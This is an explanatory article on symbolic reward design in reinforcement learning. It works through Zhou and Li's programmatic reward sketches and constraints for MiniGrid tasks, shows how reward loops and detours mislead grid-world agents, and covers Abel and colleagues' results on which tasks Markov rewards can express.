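# Symbolic reward design: does a reward function that meets its specification make an agent learn well?

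## What is symbolic reward design?

Symbolic reward design means writing an agent's reward function in an explicit symbolic form, such as a short program, a finite automaton or a logical formula. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers usually know which events in a task matter and roughly what order they should happen in, and a program or formula records this in a form people can read, edit and check. They know much less about how many points each event should earn.

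### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. In a small grid world, the state might include where the agent stands, what it carries and which doors are open, and the actions might be to turn, step forward or pick something up. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

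A reward function gives the agent a number after each step. The return is the sum of these numbers over an episode, or one attempt at the task, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now. An agent that earns its reward at a goal will therefore prefer a shorter route.

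Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, shows how rewards turn into behaviour. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

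The bracket contains a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in the table, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action to keep exploring. With enough experience of every state and action, the table converges on the true values and the agent's choices converge on an optimal policy. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table, and it also learns from rewards.

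That convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and it can take a very long time. A sparse reward is zero on nearly every step, so until the agent happens to reach a rewarded event, its updates carry no information about which actions help. A dense reward gives a signal on most steps, which can speed up learning a great deal but can also lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior.

### The two roles of a reward

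A reward function defines the task, because the optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward. It also gives the learner feedback that helps it find that policy. But a single point for finishing may define a task perfectly and still give no help to an agent that has never finished it. Adding points for intermediate progress helps the agent learn, but it also changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

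Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise problem by separating the reward from the score by which an outsider judges the agent. They called the outside score "fitness", because their interest was in how evolution might have shaped the rewards that animals feel. For a designer it is the task score. Take a learning agent A, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution over environments, and a task score F. Choosing a reward R and drawing an environment produces a history h, the full record of A learning in that environment under R. The reward design problem is to find

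R* = argmax over R of E[ F(h) ]

where E is the average over environments and over chance events during learning. People often give a simpler version, in which F scores only the policy that A ends up with. In the original, F scores the whole history, so a reward that leads to excellent behaviour after a long and wasteful apprenticeship loses marks for the apprenticeship. In both versions the learner A is part of the problem. The best reward for one learning algorithm need not be the best for another. Sorg (2011) later devoted a dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, to rewards for agents with limited abilities.

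Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is the task score itself, given as the agent earns it. They used a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored one point for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that ran for 75,000 steps. They took each reward function's best result over a range of learning rates and exploration rates, so that none did badly only because the settings did not suit it.

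Many rewards beat every reward that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of the penalty mattered as much as its sign, because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that were seldom thirsty but did not eat often enough. The most direct translation of the score, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly.

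A second experiment in the same paper had a more extreme delay. Food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could score. The best reward function rewarded it for opening boxes anyway, so it had already learned to open them when the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for food had to start learning at that point.

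These results come from exhaustive search in small worlds with one learning algorithm. Few designers can run thousands of complete training histories to find a thirst penalty of 0.04. In symbolic reward design, they instead write down what they know about the task and leave the unknown numbers open.

### The DoorKey task and its reward sketch

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use to test how well agents explore. In its DoorKey task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door in a wall and reach a goal tile on the other side. The basic version is 8 by 8 tiles, and the objects and the door change position between instances. The agent sees at most the 7 by 7 tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. By default, it receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, so an untrained agent must complete the whole sequence by luck before it can learn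 from a reward.

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, proposed using a program to specify a richer reward for such tasks. They borrowed the sketch from program synthesis, the automatic construction of software. A sketch is a program whose structure the designer writes and whose details the designer leaves open as holes. In the DoorKey sketch, the structure is a list of events and conditions, and the five holes, ?1 to ?5, stand for the numbers.

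| Event on the latest step | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal | ?1 | none |
| Agent unlocks the door | ?2 | none |
| Agent closes the door | ?3 | only while the accumulated penalty for closing does not exceed ?2; otherwise 0 |
| Agent picks up the key | ?4 | only if it has not yet unlocked the door; otherwise 0 |
| Agent drops the key | ?5 | only if it has not yet unlocked the door; otherwise 0 |

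The program takes the trajectory so far, which is the list of states and actions since the episode began. It classifies the latest step as one of the events and, if that event has a condition, searches the earlier steps. For the key, it checks whether the agent has already unlocked the door. For the door, it counts how often the agent has closed it, multiplies the count by ?3, adds ?2, and waives the penalty if the result is below zero. The reward therefore depends on history as well as the current state. It is still sparse, since the five events are rare among all the things an agent can do, but it marks the stages of the task, whereas the default reward marks only the end.

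For example, the sketch could assign rewards of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.2 for picking up the key, −0.2 for dropping it and −0.1 for closing the door. Ignoring discounting, an agent that picks up the key, unlocks the door and walks to the goal collects 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7. If it keeps closing the door, it receives −0.1 for each of the first five closings. At the sixth, the sum is 6 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = −0.1, which is below zero, so the reward for closing is 0 from then on.

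Small changes to these numbers can ruin the reward. If the penalty for dropping the key is lowered to 0.1, each round of picking it up and dropping it earns the agent 0.1. Twenty rounds earn 2 points, more than the 1.7 for completing the task. Zhou and Li describe an agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key this way and never heads for the goal. They also warn that the penalty for closing a door can be too large. An agent that has barely begun to learn may then find that doors bring mostly losses and avoid them for good, even though the task requires going through one.

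Symbolic rewards can take forms other than programs, such as reward machines, which are finite automata that track progress through a task and give a reward on each transition. A sketch can express a reward machine by adding a variable for the automaton's current state. The main alternative to symbolic rewards is to train a neural network as the reward function. A network can learn its reward from demonstrations without anyone listing the relevant events, but it is hard to read, and Zhou and Li point out that this makes it difficult to ensure that the reward meets particular correctness conditions. Such conditions are easy to state for a program with named holes.

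### The five constraints

A symbolic constraint is a logical condition on the holes. Zhou and Li give five for DoorKey in the appendix to the 2021 paper, and a valid assignment must satisfy all of them.

| Constraint in words | In symbols, as printed |
|---|---|
| No event pays more than reaching the goal | every hole ≤ ?1 |
| Picking up the key and dropping it unused brings no net gain | ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 |
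| Apart from the goal, no event pays more than unlocking the door | ?2, ?3, ?4, ?5 ≤ ?2 |
| Closing the door never earns a positive reward | ?3 ≤ 0 |
| The penalty for closing the door is mild | ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 |

The inequality in the last row appears to be a misprint. Zhou and Li label the constraint as a mild penalty for toggling the door and explain that it keeps the penalty limited, but the printed inequality does the reverse. With a reward of 0.5 for unlocking the door and −0.1 for closing it, the sum is 0.4, which violates the printed inequality even though the penalty is mild. A penalty of −0.6 would satisfy it. To limit the penalty, the inequality should be ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0, so that the penalty for closing the door once never exceeds the reward for unlocking it.

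The version published at the AAAI conference, Zhou and Li's *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2022), does not settle the matter because it has no appendix and lists only two constraints, on the goal and on the unused key. Their follow-up, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), includes the inequality with the same sign. It also explains the purpose of the program's cap at more length. If the accumulated penalty for closing the door outweighed the reward for unlocking it, an agent in training might avoid the door. That explanation also fits ≥ and not ≤.

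With the printed sign, a rule that seems to demand a harsh penalty would in practice abolish it. If ?3 + ?2 is below zero, the sketch's own check fails at the first closing and waives the penalty. The exception is a sum of exactly zero, when the agent is penalized for only one closing. The sign also affects the rewards for unlocking the door and reaching the goal, which cannot be negative with ≥ but can be with ≤. For example, setting all five holes to −1 satisfies every constraint as printed, and the agent then loses a point for reaching the goal.

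### Programmatic reward design, defined

Zhou and Li define a programmatic reward design problem as a tuple ⟨e, ?e, H, c⟩ with four parts:

- e is the sketch, the program with its numbers missing;
- ?e is the set of holes in the sketch;
- H is the set of values that the holes may take, which for DoorKey means any five real numbers;
- c is the symbolic constraint.

A solution is any program made by filling the holes with an assignment h from H that satisfies the constraint c. The definition allows constraints to combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A true condition counts as 1 and a false one as −1, "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. The constraint holds if the result is at least zero. In their experiments, Zhou and Li combine conditions only with "and", and each condition is a linear inequality like those in the table.

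In the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, the quality of a reward depends on a learner, a distribution of environments and a task score. The tuple ⟨e, ?e, H, c⟩ includes none of the three, so a solution can be checked with arithmetic on the five numbers, without running an agent or even knowing how the door works. The check is quick and certain for this reason, but for the same reason it can't guarantee much about training. Zhou and Li state directly after the definition that a solution is not guaranteed to be an effective reward, and they repeat the warning for the automata in their follow-up.

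### Constraint-satisfying, correct and effective rewards

Three properties of a reward function are easy to confuse, and DoorKey is small enough to pull them apart by hand.

A reward is *constraint-satisfying* if its numbers meet every stated constraint. It is *correct* if the intended policy is optimal under it. For example, an assignment might give 1 for reaching the goal, 1 for unlocking the door, −1 for closing the door, −3 for picking up the key and −3 for dropping it. This assignment meets all five constraints, whichever sign the last one has. But the agent cannot unlock the door without the key, and picking up the key gives −3 while everything that follows adds at most 2. The optimal policy is therefore to leave the key on the floor. The constraints allow this because they set a maximum reward for picking up the key but no minimum.

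Setting every hole to zero also satisfies the constraints. Every policy then earns the same return, so the intended policy is optimal only because it ties with all the others, including one that stands still. A useful definition of correctness must also require policies that fail the task to score strictly less than the intended one.

A correct reward function can also break the constraints. Consider one that gives 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for picking up the key, −0.1 for dropping it, and nothing for unlocking the door. This violates the rule that unlocking the door must earn at least as much reward as picking up the key. Yet an agent that maximises its discounted return will still fetch the key and go to the goal, since it gains nothing by dropping the key and picking it up again. The constraints record a designer's judgement about what a sensible reward looks like, and satisfying them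 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the intended policy to be optimal.

A reward is *effective* if a given learning algorithm reaches the intended behaviour with it in a practical amount of training. If the goal reward is set to 1 and the other four holes to zero, the reward function has the same form as MiniGrid's default, which rewards the agent only for reaching the goal. This function satisfies all five constraints. With discounting it is also correct, because the agent does best by finishing the task as quickly as possible. But it gives no reward for progress towards the goal, so whether an agent learns from it in reasonable time depends on the size of the grid, the learning algorithm and the number of training steps the designer can run.

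Even the scale of the rewards can affect learning. Every DoorKey constraint compares holes with one another or with zero, so multiplying the values of all five holes by a thousand keeps a valid assignment valid. It also leaves the ranking of policies by return unchanged. However, many practical algorithms maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration, and Zhou and Li build their method on an objective of this kind. The bonus has little effect if the rewards are a thousand times larger, and it can outweigh them if they are a thousand times smaller.

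An effective reward is not necessarily correct either. A reward may contain an exploit that beats the intended behaviour and still train an agent well if the learner never discovers the exploit. A stronger learner or a longer run might find it. Arithmetic on the values in the holes is enough to establish that a reward satisfies its constraints, but establishing correctness also requires knowledge of the environment. Effectiveness depends on the reward, environment, learner and training budget together, and usually the only way to determine it is to train an agent, as Zhou and Li did with random values that met their constraints.

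## Is any reward that satisfies the constraints good enough?

No. Setting all five DoorKey holes to zero turns every constraint into 0 ≤ 0, so all of them hold.

A Q-learning agent learns nothing from this reward. If its table starts at zero, each update combines a reward of 0 with a best next value of 0, so the entry stays at 0 whatever the learning rate. After ten million steps, the agent still acts at random. If a learner also earns a bonus for randomness, that bonus is its whole objective, so acting at random is the best it can do.

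A designer could add a constraint that the goal reward be positive. That would exclude the all-zero reward but little else, since a goal reward of one billionth with four zeros would pass. The constraints are weak because they are all comparisons that allow equality, and zeros satisfy every such comparison. Zhou and Li's 2022 follow-up lists constraints of the same form for two harder tasks, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, so zeros pass there too.

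### What a constraint rules out

The constraints are still worth having, and the one on the key shows why. Write a for the reward for picking up the key and d for the reward for dropping it. An agent that stands next to the key and alternates between the two actions receives a now, d one step later, a again the step after that, and so on. Its discounted return is

a + γd + γ²a + γ³d + … = (a + γd) / (1 − γ²)

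With a = 0.5, d = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor in Zhou and Li's experiments, the numerator is 0.401 and the denominator 0.0199, so the loop is worth about 20. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Even if unlocking the door also earns 1, the most the constraints allow, completing the whole task earns at most 2.5. A time limit doesn't help much, because the loop is still worth about 12.8 if the episode ends after 100 steps. An agent that keeps dropping the key has therefore found a policy that earns much more reward than the intended one, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

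A larger penalty solves the problem only if it is very nearly as large as the reward. With d = −0.45, nine tenths of the pick-up reward, the agent still gets more from the loop, about 2.7, than from completing the task. A rule that only required some penalty for dropping the key would therefore be too weak. The actual constraint, a + d ≤ 0, requires the penalty to be at least as large as the pick-up reward.

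With a = 0.5, the smallest penalty that satisfies the constraints is 0.5. The loop is then worth about 0.25 rather than zero, because each penalty arrives one step after the reward it cancels and discounting shrinks it slightly. This remainder is harmless because an agent that picks up the key once and keeps it already has 0.5, and dropping the key can only lower its return. The same holds for any positive a, because with d = −a the loop is worth a/(1 + γ), which is less than a.

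One addition thus excludes an unlimited number of bad assignments without anyone training an agent, for any DoorKey grid size and any learning algorithm. The agent can't collect reward by looping through the other events in the sketch either, because the door unlocks only once, closing it never earns a reward, and the key events earn nothing after it is open. But an agent with no loop to exploit still has to find the goal, and the constraints contain no information about how hard that is.

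### Rare goals and tempting detours

Zhou and Li give two reasons why reward values that satisfy the constraints can still fail, and explain both with a small automaton. In state A the task has begun, in state B it is complete, and in state C some other event of interest has happened. The agent can go from A to B directly, with probability p1 and reward ?1, or through C. The transition from A to C has probability p2 and reward ?2, and the one from C to B has probability p4 and reward ?4. Another transition, which does not complete the task, has probability p3 and reward ?3. The probabilities depend on the environment and the agent's policy, and the designer does not know them.

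Suppose that p1 = 0.001, p2 = 0.1 and p4 = 0.005, and that each is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The direct route then works once in 1,000 attempts, and the route through C works once in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005).

The simplest way to fill in the rewards is to reward only task completion, setting ?1 = ?4 = 1 and giving all other transitions one shared value. According to Zhou and Li, many methods that derive a reward from a logical specification end up doing this. An agent that tries the direct route 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the completion reward, and after 3,000 attempts the chance is 5%. Until its first success, it is no better off than an agent trained on zeros. It could reach C about a hundred times in 1,000 attempts, but reaching C brings no reward, so those visits don't help it. The problem also affects newer methods. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement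 Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) describes rewards translated from linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time, as fundamentally sparse, and identifies exploration as the obstacle to using them on larger problems.

The natural remedy is to pay something for reaching C, and this leads to the second failure. With ?1 = ?4 = 1, the average reward per attempt is

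- direct route: p1 = 0.001
- route through C: p2 × ?2 + p2 × p4 = 0.1 × ?2 + 0.0005

The route through C earns more reward once ?2 exceeds 0.005. If the designer gives 0.1 for C, a tenth of the reward for finishing, the detour earns 0.0105 per attempt, more than ten times as much as the direct route, even though it completes the task half as often. Zhou and Li criticize a 2019 method by Camacho and colleagues, which places rewards on all transitions without accounting for the environment's dynamics. They describe the detour as a local optimum where the learner wastes training episodes before it finds the better route. With a plain bonus like the one here, the result is worse, because the detour is the best policy under the reward.

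Could another constraint prevent this? The bonus is safe only if

?2 < p1/p2 − p4

which is 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005 in the example. The right-hand side consists entirely of probabilities. A rule such as "C pays no more than the goal" permits a bonus two hundred times too large, and no rule that only compares rewards with each other can do the job for every environment. If p4 were 0.05 instead of 0.005, the right-hand side would be negative. The route through C would then complete the task five times as often as the direct one, and a bonus for C would point the agent the right way. The rewards and constraints would be the same in both environments, but the bonus would mislead the agent in one and help it in the other.

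The example depends on how one reads the probabilities. Zhou and Li consider the direct route better when p2 × p4 is less than p1, which is right if a failed attempt ends the episode. If the agent can instead stay where it is and keep trying, and each probability applies to a single step, the direct route takes 1,000 steps on average. The detour takes 210, with 10 to reach C and another 200 to reach B. If the agent also falls back from C to A with probability q on each step, the detour takes 210 + 2,000q steps, and the direct route is faster only when q is above about 0.4. This weakens the example as a general claim about detours, but it strengthens the case for knowing the dynamics, because which route is better depends on what happens after a failure.

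*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* addresses this lack of information by estimating how the automaton moves between its states, starting from a prior guess. It then derives the bonuses from those estimates.

### Hand-set values in KeyCorridor

The three-state automaton is a thought experiment, but Zhou and Li's 2022 follow-up contains a real case, a 7 by 7 version of the KeyCorridor task. The agent has to open doors until it finds the room with the key, pick up the key, unlock one more door, drop the key because it can carry only one thing at a time, and pick up a target object. Zhou and Li report in their conference slides that reinforcement learning algorithms fail on this task when the agent is rewarded only for picking up the target.

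For the comparison they built a reward machine with eight rewards and set the values by hand:

| Hole | ?1 | ?2 | ?3 | ?4 | ?5 | ?6 | ?7 | ?8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Here ?1 is the reward for picking up the target. The other positive values reward opening doors, unlocking the locked door and dropping the key afterwards. The negative values penalise closing doors and picking the key up again once the door is unlocked. Agents trained on this machine had achieved nothing after 5 million steps, even though these values look sensible and meet the two constraints that Zhou and Li mention for this example, ?6 + ?7 ≤ 0 and ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0. Both sums are exactly zero.

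Zhou and Li then changed the machine's structure without changing the numbers. The new version could count events, such as how many doors the agent has opened before finding the key, and use the counts in its conditions. Agents trained on it did better. They improved again when Zhou and Li kept this structure but raised ?2 from 0 to 0.1 and lowered ?6 from 0.1 to 0. Agents did best with values that Zhou and Li's algorithm inferred from expert demonstrations.

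The counts solve a problem that no fixed door reward can. If every opened door earns a reward, the agent can keep opening doors and ignore the key. If opening doors is penalized, the agent stops searching. The full KeyCorridor machine in Zhou and Li's appendix rewards some door openings, then subtracts those rewards from the reward for the key. Say the key is worth 0.5, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.1. The machine multiplies the number of doors opened by 0.2, the difference between the two door values, and rewards another door only while the product is below 0.5. The agent therefore receives 0.1 for each of the first two doors and nothing for the third. When the agent finds the key, the machine subtracts the 0.2 already given and gives it the remaining 0.3. The total is 0.5 however many doors the agent opens, but some of it comes early enough to guide the search.

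The KeyCorridor case does not show that a reward function satisfying a thorough list of constraints can fail, because the hand-set values break a constraint in the longer list for this task in the same appendix. Under that constraint, the reward for opening a door, minus the (negative) reward for closing one, cannot exceed the reward for first picking up the key. The hand-set values give at least 0.1 for opening, −0.1 for closing and nothing for the key, so the difference is at least 0.2 and the limit is 0. A designer with the full list would have rejected these values before training. The case does show that reasonable-looking numbers can fail completely and that changes of 0.1 can matter.

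People usually design rewards by adjusting numbers after watching agents train. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes reward design as typically requiring expertise and trial and error. The automated methods it compares, which use language models to write the reward code, also revise that code using feedback from trained policies.

### Random values that meet the full list

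Zhou and Li tested the full lists in the appendix to the 2021 paper. For each of three tasks, they generated three random assignments that satisfied every constraint and trained agents on the resulting rewards. They compared these agents with two other groups, one trained on values inferred from demonstrations and one trained on the default reward. They measured performance by the average default reward per episode, so an agent could not score well merely by collecting points for keys and doors.

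They ran the test in large versions of the tasks. DoorKey had a 16 by 16 grid, and ObstructedMaze-Full had up to nine rooms, most of them locked, with balls blocking the doors and keys hidden in boxes. They trained the agent in DoorKey and ObstructedMaze with PPO, a standard method for training neural-network policies. For KeyCorridor they used AGAC, which is designed to explore more widely.

| Task | Random valid values against the default reward | Random valid values against inferred values |
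|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 by 16 | Better performance with less training | Slower |
| KeyCorridor | Slower | Slower |
| ObstructedMaze-Full | Not reported in the text | Competitive early on, then performance tended to fall |

In DoorKey, almost any reward that sensibly marks the stages of the task seems to help. The task has only one key and one door, and the constraints already rule out the obvious exploit. DoorKey is the experiment's strongest support for the view that satisfying the constraints is enough, but even there the inferred values did better.

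In KeyCorridor, agents trained with the random values learned more slowly than agents with no intermediate rewards, even though those values encoded all of the designer's knowledge about which events matter and how their rewards should compare. A partial reward that slightly overvalues the wrong stage can add more training than it saves. When Zhou and Li repeated the test in 2022 with reward machines in place of programs, the agents with random values in KeyCorridor did not perform at all. The inferred values still led to high performance there, but required about as much training as the default reward, whereas in 2021 they had been the most efficient of the three.

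In ObstructedMaze-Full the agents began well and then got worse at the task as training continued. Zhou and Li do not explain the decline. The agents may have gradually found ways to earn intermediate rewards without finishing the task, in which case the reward was incorrect and early training had not yet exposed the flaw. Or training may have become unstable for an unrelated reason. A plot of the reward the agents were trained on would help to distinguish these explanations. If that reward kept rising while the task score fell, the first would be likely. Whatever the cause, someone who had stopped the experiment early would have judged these values about as good as the inferred ones.

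One failure is enough to refute the claim that every satisfying assignment is effective, and the KeyCorridor runs include several. But testing three assignments per task gives much weaker evidence about how common failure is. If 60% of all the assignments the procedure could generate were as good as the inferred values, three random draws would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Zhou and Li also report the results only as learning curves, and all three tasks come from the same family of grid worlds.

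Zhou and Li also didn't draw their "random" assignments evenly from all the valid ones. They trained a small network to output values, and its only objective was to avoid a penalty for breaking constraints. The penalty has no effect once every constraint holds, so the values probably ended up near the edge of the permitted region. In DoorKey, for example, the edge is where dropping the key only just cancels the reward for picking it up. Assignments from deeper inside the region might train agents better or worse, but this experiment can't show which.

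Inferring the values from demonstrations does not make a reward effective everywhere either. For ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li designed three reward machines and inferred values for each in a two-room maze. The machine that performed best in that maze did worse than both of the others in the nine-room maze. Unlike the others, it cancelled the rewards since the previous unlocking each time the agent unlocked a door, and rewarded only the steps that had led to the new unlocking, such as opening the box that held the right key. Zhou and Li suspect that this left too few rewards for an agent to learn from in the larger maze.

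### Training with weaker constraints

Even if satisfying the constraints does not make a reward effective, leaving them out can make it worse. The algorithm that infers values from demonstrations normally searches for values that fit the demonstrations and obey the constraints. Zhou and Li removed the constraints in the 8 by 8 DoorKey task. With almost the same amount of training, the resulting agent reached the same performance as one trained on the default reward, which is given only at the end. Both did worse than the agent trained with the constraints, so in this task the constraints accounted for the whole advantage over the default reward.

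The constraints mattered more on the harder tasks. In the 2022 version, the algorithm without constraints still produced a good policy in DoorKey, though it needed more training. It did not reach high performance in KeyCorridor or the two-room ObstructedMaze. A few demonstrations are compatible with many sets of rewards, and the number of possible sets grows with the number of holes. DoorKey has five holes, KeyCorridor eight and ObstructedMaze twelve.

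Zhou and Li also tried an intermediate list of constraints, which kept the sign of each reward but dropped the comparisons between rewards. In KeyCorridor, for example, the full list requires that dropping the used key and picking it up again bring no net gain. The weaker list requires only that dropping the key earn at least zero and picking it up again earn at most zero. Rewards of 0.5 for dropping it and −0.1 for picking it up satisfy the weaker list, but by the same arithmetic as in DoorKey, an agent could earn about 20 by repeating the two actions.

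The loop evidently did not ruin training. In 2021, Zhou and Li found that the signs alone beat the default reward in KeyCorridor, although training was less stable than with the full list. In 2022, the signs alone led to about the same final performance as the full list in both KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, and required less training in KeyCorridor. The demonstrations probably kept the search away from the worst values, since an expert who finishes the task does not stand beside a door repeatedly picking up and dropping a key.

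Zhou and Li suggest that the comparisons had excluded some good values along with the bad ones. This is plausible because the designer writes these rules before anyone has trained an agent, and a rule that sounds prudent may exclude values that a particular learner needs. Adding rules narrows the search and removes more exploits, but each rule can also remove an effective reward, and checking the remaining values against the rules will not reveal the loss.

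## Can every intended behaviour be captured by a reward function?

The answer depends on what counts as a behaviour. If the designer wants one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other will capture it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the question rather trivial. The method doesn't help in practice, because a designer who knows the right action in every state doesn't need to train an agent.

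Most designers have something looser in mind than a single correct policy. In DoorKey, many routes to the goal are acceptable, and an agent that unlocks the door and then gets lost has done better than one that stood still. A task that involves several policies and how they compare may have no reward function, or at least no Markov one. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the next state). The DoorKey program is not Markov because its rewards also depend on earlier steps.

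### Three ways to state a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only rewards. They consider three forms of task. In each, a policy's value is its expected discounted return from the starting state.

| Task | What Alice specifies | When a reward realises it |
|---|---|---|
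| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good; all others are bad | Every good policy is optimal and every bad one has a lower value |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or equal to which others | The values of the policies follow the same order |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which sequences of N steps are better than which others | The discounted returns of the sequences follow the same order |

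They also allow a looser version for sets of policies, in which the good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one.

Naming the best policy leaves open how the other policies compare. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal quickly" picks out the best policy, but it doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start. Skalse and Abate point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that the learner might produce.

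### The "exactly one of two" task

For each form of task, Abel and colleagues found examples that no Markov reward can capture. The simplest has two states and two actions, and the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The policy π12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so π12 and π21 are good and π11 and π22 are bad.

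The actions do not affect which state comes next, so every policy makes the same discounted number of visits to each state. Call these numbers n1 and n2, and write R(s, a) for the reward for action a in state s. Then

V(πij) = n1 R(1, i) + n2 R(2, j)

and adding up the values gives

V(π11) + V(π22) = V(π12) + V(π21)

Suppose π12 and π21 are both optimal, with value V\*. The right-hand side is then 2V\*. Neither of the bad policies, π11 and π22, can be worth more than V\*, so both must be worth exactly V\* for the two sides to be equal, which makes them optimal too. The looser version also fails, because if both good policies were worth more than both bad ones, the right-hand side would be larger than the left.

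No reward function can capture the opposite task, using the same action in both states, for the same reason. For example, an agent may be allowed to drive on the left or on the right, provided it does the same on every street. A reward function can favour one side on each street, but it can't make the better side on one street depend on which side the agent uses on another. Abel and colleagues give a grid-world version, "always move the same direction", where the state is the agent's position and the four good policies are always up, always down, always left and always right.

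A more general argument also covers environments where actions affect the next state. Changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the value. If every good policy beats every bad one, a path that starts from a good policy passes only through good policies. The good policies must therefore be connected, meaning that single changes can lead from any one to any other through good policies only. "Always left" and "always up" differ in every square, and all the policies between them are bad, so they don't meet this condition.

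Another of their counterexamples is less worrying, because the good policy and the bad one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they produce exactly the same behaviour.

### Finding a reward with a linear program

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a realising reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The weights are the discounted visits that the policy makes to each state and action:

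ρ(s, a) = Σ γ^t × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The value is then the sum of ρ(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. With a known environment, anyone can compute ρ before choosing any rewards, and every comparison between two policies becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state.
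2. Compute ρ for every good policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all good policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to be worth less by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards need upper and lower limits here, because scaling them up would otherwise increase the margin forever.

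The rewards realise the task if the largest ε is above zero; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the "exactly one of two" task, the fringe consists of π11 and π22. Each must be worth at least ε less than either good policy, so their values must sum to at least 2ε less than those of the two good policies. But the two sums are always equal, so ε can only be zero.

Checking only the fringe keeps the calculation small. The grid with the fire has nine squares where the agent chooses among four actions, so there are 262,144 deterministic policies. Each policy has only 27 neighbours, so a task with two good policies needs at most 54 fringe comparisons. Abel and colleagues bound the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies. The bound should also include the number of states, but the fringe is still small. Checking the fringe is enough because any bad policy can be improved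 step by step until it enters the good set, and the last bad policy on that path belongs to the fringe. If the good policies outperform every fringe policy, they also outperform every other bad policy.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, but that description can be huge, since a complete ordering of policies must include every policy. The result also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If the designer allows only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof turns the choice between 0 and 1 for each state into a choice between true and false in a logic puzzle.

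Zhou and Li's constraints for DoorKey are also linear inequalities on rewards, but the linear program's coefficients come from the environment, so the program can establish correctness. It could in principle solve for the holes in a sketch instead of a separate reward for each state, as long as the return is a weighted sum of the holes. DoorKey's cap on the penalty for closing the door violates this condition, because whether a particular closing is penalised depends on the values of ?2 and ?3. A bigger obstacle is that the designer needs a full model of the environment and a list of good policies.

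### One reward for several environments

Designers usually want a reward that works in more than one environment, such as every layout of DoorKey. Abel and colleagues show that their method extends to this case if the environments share states and actions. The designer pools the inequalities from all the environments and solves one larger program. But there may be no single reward that realises the task in every environment, even if each environment has one that does.

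Their example has two environments in which the agent starts in one of two states at random. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this leads the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so state 1 should have the higher reward. In the second, it leads the agent to state 2 and keeps it there, so state 2 must have the higher reward.

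This example works only because the reward depends on the state alone. A reward of 1 for taking the right action in each state would realise the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not construct one.

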